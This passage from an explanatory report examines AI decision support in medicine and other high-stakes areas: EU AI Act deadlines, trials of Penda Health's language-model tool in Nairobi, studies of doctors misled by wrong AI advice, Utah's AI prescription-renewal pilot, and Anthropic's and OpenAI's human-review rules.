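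The AI Act also gives people a right similar to those in decision law. They can ask an organisation to explain the role a system's output played in a decision that seriously affects them, if the system's use is on the Act's high-risk list. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when the decision isn't solely automated. A patient who lost the last bed after emergency triage could ask for an explanation even if a doctor had made the final choice.

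#### The later deadlines

The Omnibus postponed the date from which manufacturers must comply with Article 14 but did not change the article's wording. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
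|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason for the delay. This is a fair reason, because manufacturers can't easily demonstrate compliance before the standards exist. Meanwhile, the GDPR and medical-device law still apply, but hospitals and ambulance services can use new systems that weren't designed to meet Article 14.

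Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A manufacturer that first supplies a ward alert to a hospital in July 2028 could therefore supply it to hundreds more without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason not to change old models, which is unfortunate for clinical software that needs regular updates as patients and treatments change.

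### Five systems compared

The table shows the usual arrangement for each system. If a hospital or insurer let software act without a person involved, that software would fall more fully under laws on automated decisions about people.

| System | Who acts | Time to intervene | Personal data used? | Main kind of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | The car | About a second, or none | Not necessarily | Vehicle safety |
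| Ward alert | Nurses and doctors | Minutes to hours | Yes | Medical devices; in the EU, also the AI Act from August 2028 |
| Ranking for the last intensive-care bed | The doctor who allocates the bed | Minutes to hours | Yes | Medical devices; decision law if the ranking largely determines the choice |
| Triage of emergency calls | A dispatcher | Seconds to minutes | Yes | In the EU, the AI Act from December 2027; decision law if nobody really reviews the ranking |
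| Insurer's model that refuses treatment | The insurer's software or staff | Days, including any appeal | Yes | Decision law and insurance law |

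## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

A language model can advise on almost any case described in words, so it can help in situations that a risk score doesn't cover, but it is much harder to test. In Nairobi, clinicians made fewer errors when a language model checked their work, though a later randomised trial found no clear benefit for patients. The companies that make these models require human review of high-stakes advice, but they can rarely tell whether it happens.

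### No fixed list of answers

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text that generates text in response to its input. An emergency brake has one action. Stanford's ward score is one number about one kind of event, so the hospital could check it against past stays. A language model may be asked about a rash and then about a tenancy dispute. Nobody can list the questions in advance, so no single sensitivity or positive predictive value describes the model.

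Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has used both kinds of software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its older system, which showed reminders based on decision trees for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40 to over 90 per cent, helped by other improvements Penda made at the time. But the reminders covered only conditions for which somebody had written rules.

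Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, sends the notes from each visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of clinical guidelines and some sample responses. The model returns a colour showing how severe any problem is, a reason and a suggested action.

Stanford's alert threshold is a number, but Penda sets its threshold in words, with examples in its prompt of what deserves a red alert. In early tests, gaps in a patient's history triggered too many red alerts, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. A hospital can calculate how many patients a score would miss at each threshold, but changing a sentence in a prompt can affect many kinds of response at once. The clinic therefore has to test again after changing the prompt, as it must when it switches to a newer model.

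A language model can also easily gain more authority without becoming any better at medicine. The model informs or recommends when a clinician reads its text, but it acts when other software treats the same text as an instruction to order a drug.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult runs whenever an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and returns a green, yellow or red result. Green means no concern, yellow is a notice the officer may ignore, and red is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

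Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. An early version ran only when officers clicked a button, and they used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to take the explanation back.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, some with AI Consult and some without. Independent doctors reviewed patient records for errors. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

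| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits needed to avoid one error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

These are useful reductions, though nearly half of visits still had a treatment error. Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI or Penda, both of which have an interest in the result. The reviewers saw only the records, so an officer who wrote fuller notes because of an alert could seem to give better care without treating the patient differently.

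During the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent. Officers may have learned to avoid the errors, which would be the opposite of skill loss, or learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. When Penda telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

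### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, run between April and July 2025. In the trial, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics were assigned to work with or without the tool. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

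Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. Adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

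A large benefit within two weeks is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare, with 14 patients affected in one group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

They also question whether treatment failure is the right outcome to measure for such a general tool. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch a suspected heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. She said that on any other day the child would have gone home. A defect like this might cause no trouble for 14 days, in which case missing it would not have counted as a treatment failure. But one case doesn't show how many alerts wasted a clinician's time.

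For the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. They rated 92 per cent of the model's responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28 per cent of cases. Since so much of the advice was sound, under-use was probably a bigger problem in these clinics than uncritical trust. Under-use may also help explain why better advice had no clear effect on patients.

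Running the model cost about 4 US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth having. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. Neither figure includes the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show the opposite problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

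Doctors who received advice with no inserted errors put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those whose advice had errors inserted in three cases. If those three cases account for the whole gap, accuracy on them was about 29 percentage points lower. The doctors could ignore the advice, but about 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

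The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't establish how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. Part of the gap may come from the loss of good advice. Half the advice in the trial was wrong, a much higher rate than Penda's reviewers found.

Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that searches medical texts and cites them. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then to revise their answers after seeing the assistant's. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

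Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether the cited sources supported the assistant's answer. In cases where the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not randomise the citations, so doctors who were already unsure may have been readier to see support in a source. Still, people often recommend citations as a way to catch a model's errors, and here they seem to have worked only when the doctor could tell that they were irrelevant.

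*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it reviews tested this directly.

An experiment with 101 American radiologists gives some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. A diagnosis without explanation or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not clearly improve accuracy.

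When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 30 per cent of the radiologists' answers matched the model's after step-by-step reasoning, 31 per cent matched after the bare diagnosis, and 80 per cent matched the model's first choice after the ranked list. The longer explanation didn't make radiologists more likely to follow a mistake, but a list that looked like normal medical practice apparently did. The comparison isn't exact, because the model made different mistakes in each format and some radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

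Warning doctors about a model's reliability may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, half the advice from a ChatGPT model was deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on medical tests and a traffic-light rating of each answer, derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without this information (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings can help only where the other models don't make the same mistake, and models trained on similar text may often share mistakes.

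### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which language-model software from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The pilot could remove the doctor from individual decisions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that it covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company follows a contract with safety and privacy terms.

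The software can't start a new treatment. It renews a licensed clinician's existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). It checks the patient's identity and looks for reasons the drug might be unsafe, then passes uncertain cases to a clinician (Medical Economics, *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program*, 2026). The pilot excludes high-risk drugs.

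Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors reduce their oversight in steps, reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Under the later review, a patient may already be taking the drug when a doctor first looks at the case. Doctronic must also tell patients that they are dealing with AI.

The first five months of results cover only the phase in which doctors still reviewed the software's work. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, doctors would disagree with about 65 recommended renewals in every 1,000 requests. Some of these disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion.

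The 91 per cent agreement means little without knowing what share of all requests the doctors would have renewed anyway, as with the hiring manager who agreed with her software 97 times in 100. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, the sample was small, and seeing the recommendation could have influenced them. Utah has started an independent review. Having doctors decide each case before seeing the software's recommendation would be more informative.

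Utah's Medical Licensing Board demanded an immediate shutdown of the prescription-renewal pilot in April, warning that automated renewals bypass important clinical safeguards. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the board's members felt blindsided by the pilot, and that officials kept it running. One dispute concerns how much information the software has about each patient. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's health record, and compared the software's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for a routine renewal, but a clinician who knows the patient may notice something no form covers that is a reason to stop the drug.

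Before the pilot, Doctronic published a study in which its system reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care video or phone consultations, and a matching treatment plan in 99 per cent. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. However, urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription, and agreement with clinicians doesn't show that patients did well. The case for the pilot rests more on access, because a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure tablets, which is dangerous.

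### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, and OpenAI both restrict how customers may use their models for important decisions. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy* with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). The tracking site ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's policy to 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's has been in effect since 20 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
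|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Recommendations about an individual, and some physical actions | "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas" |
| Areas on both lists | Medicine, law, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, government services, migration | The same |
| Human review | "A qualified person must meaningfully review" the recommendation before use | No automation "without human review" |
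| Who may review | Someone with relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one | Not specified, except for advice that requires a licence |
| Disclosure to the person affected | They "must be clearly told that AI was used" | No specific rule for these decisions |

The reviewer Anthropic requires must have authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for the result. This resembles California's test for human involvement, but in California a proper review can take a decision outside the rules, whereas Anthropic requires review whenever its rule applies. Anthropic waives review for some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim.

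OpenAI's prohibition covers steps that "materially affect a person’s rights, safety, access to essential services" or other important interests. A saved copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that the previous version, from October 2025, referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also includes actions, transactions and submissions, which suits agents that can file a form or move money.

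OpenAI separately restricts tailored advice that requires a licence. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* quotes the October 2025 version of the policy, which prohibited the "provision" of such advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The current wording covers "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, so it is aimed more clearly at companies than at a person asking about her own symptoms.

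Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to output that consumers see, and excluded dealings between businesses. The present policy is broader and also covers an employer who uses Claude to rank applicants, even if the applicants never see the ranking. It is less clear how the rule works for someone who asks Claude about her own symptoms, since she is both the user who must arrange a review and the person the review protects.

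The policies also cover machines such as cars. OpenAI's list of sensitive areas includes "product safety components". If Claude's output can steer or brake a vehicle without human approval, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can stop it at any time and safety limits that work independently of the model. The independent limits are the more realistic protection when there is only a second to act.

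### Can a developer tell whether anyone reads the answer?

Suppose a company asks a model to rank 40 job applicants. The request and the ranking may look the same whether a trained manager then reads every application or software rejects the bottom 30. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor use and can cut off customers who break the rules, but monitoring the model's inputs and outputs doesn't show how the customer uses the ranking.

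Developers can see more when the model acts than when it only advises. If an agent ranks applicants and immediately emails the rejections through a tool, the record may show that nobody had time to review them, although a manager could have approved the list in another program. Oversight rules are therefore hardest to enforce for advice, because a person can approve it without properly reviewing it and no record would show it.

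Both companies also publish guidance on how their models should behave, Anthropic in a constitution for Claude and OpenAI in its Model Spec. This guidance can shape how a model responds, for example by making it ask whether a person will review its answer or decline to make the final decision. But it doesn't enable the model to verify that a customer who claims to be a doctor is one.

A developer could require customers in high-risk areas to keep records of who reviewed what, and could audit a sample. That would cost money and could mean inspecting confidential medical or personnel files. It would not cover models that people run on their own computers. The assistant in Chanda and colleagues' study used Llama 4 Scout, which anyone can download, so its developer may never see the questions.

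Neither policy gives the affected person a right to an explanation or an appeal. A rejected applicant has to rely on the law for those, even if the employer broke the developer's rules.

### When there is no professional to ask

Strict review rules depend on a qualified person being available. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. If a rule prevents people from getting tailored medical advice without a professional, they may rely on a guess or a neighbour's opinion instead of seeing a doctor.

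Anthropic's definition of a qualified person is broad enough to include Penda's clinical officers, so its review requirement would allow a tool like AI Consult. General information about a condition doesn't need review. The requirement matters most for a patient who can't reach any clinic and wants to know what to do about her own symptoms.

It is uncertain how much a language model's advice helps patients. In a randomised trial led by the Oxford Internet Institute, people who asked AI about medical scenarios made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search (Reuters, *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*, 2026). A model may know the right answer and still fail to help if the patient leaves out an important symptom or misunderstands the reply. But advice that is no better than a search isn't necessarily harmful, and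 newer models may do better.

The case for waiving prior review is strongest for tasks such as Utah's renewals, where a clinician has already chosen the treatment and uncertain cases still go to a person. It is weaker for a new diagnosis, because the model relies on what the patient thinks to mention. A trial among people who have no clinician could compare unreviewed advice with what they do now, counting both the illnesses caught and the people wrongly told to stay at home.
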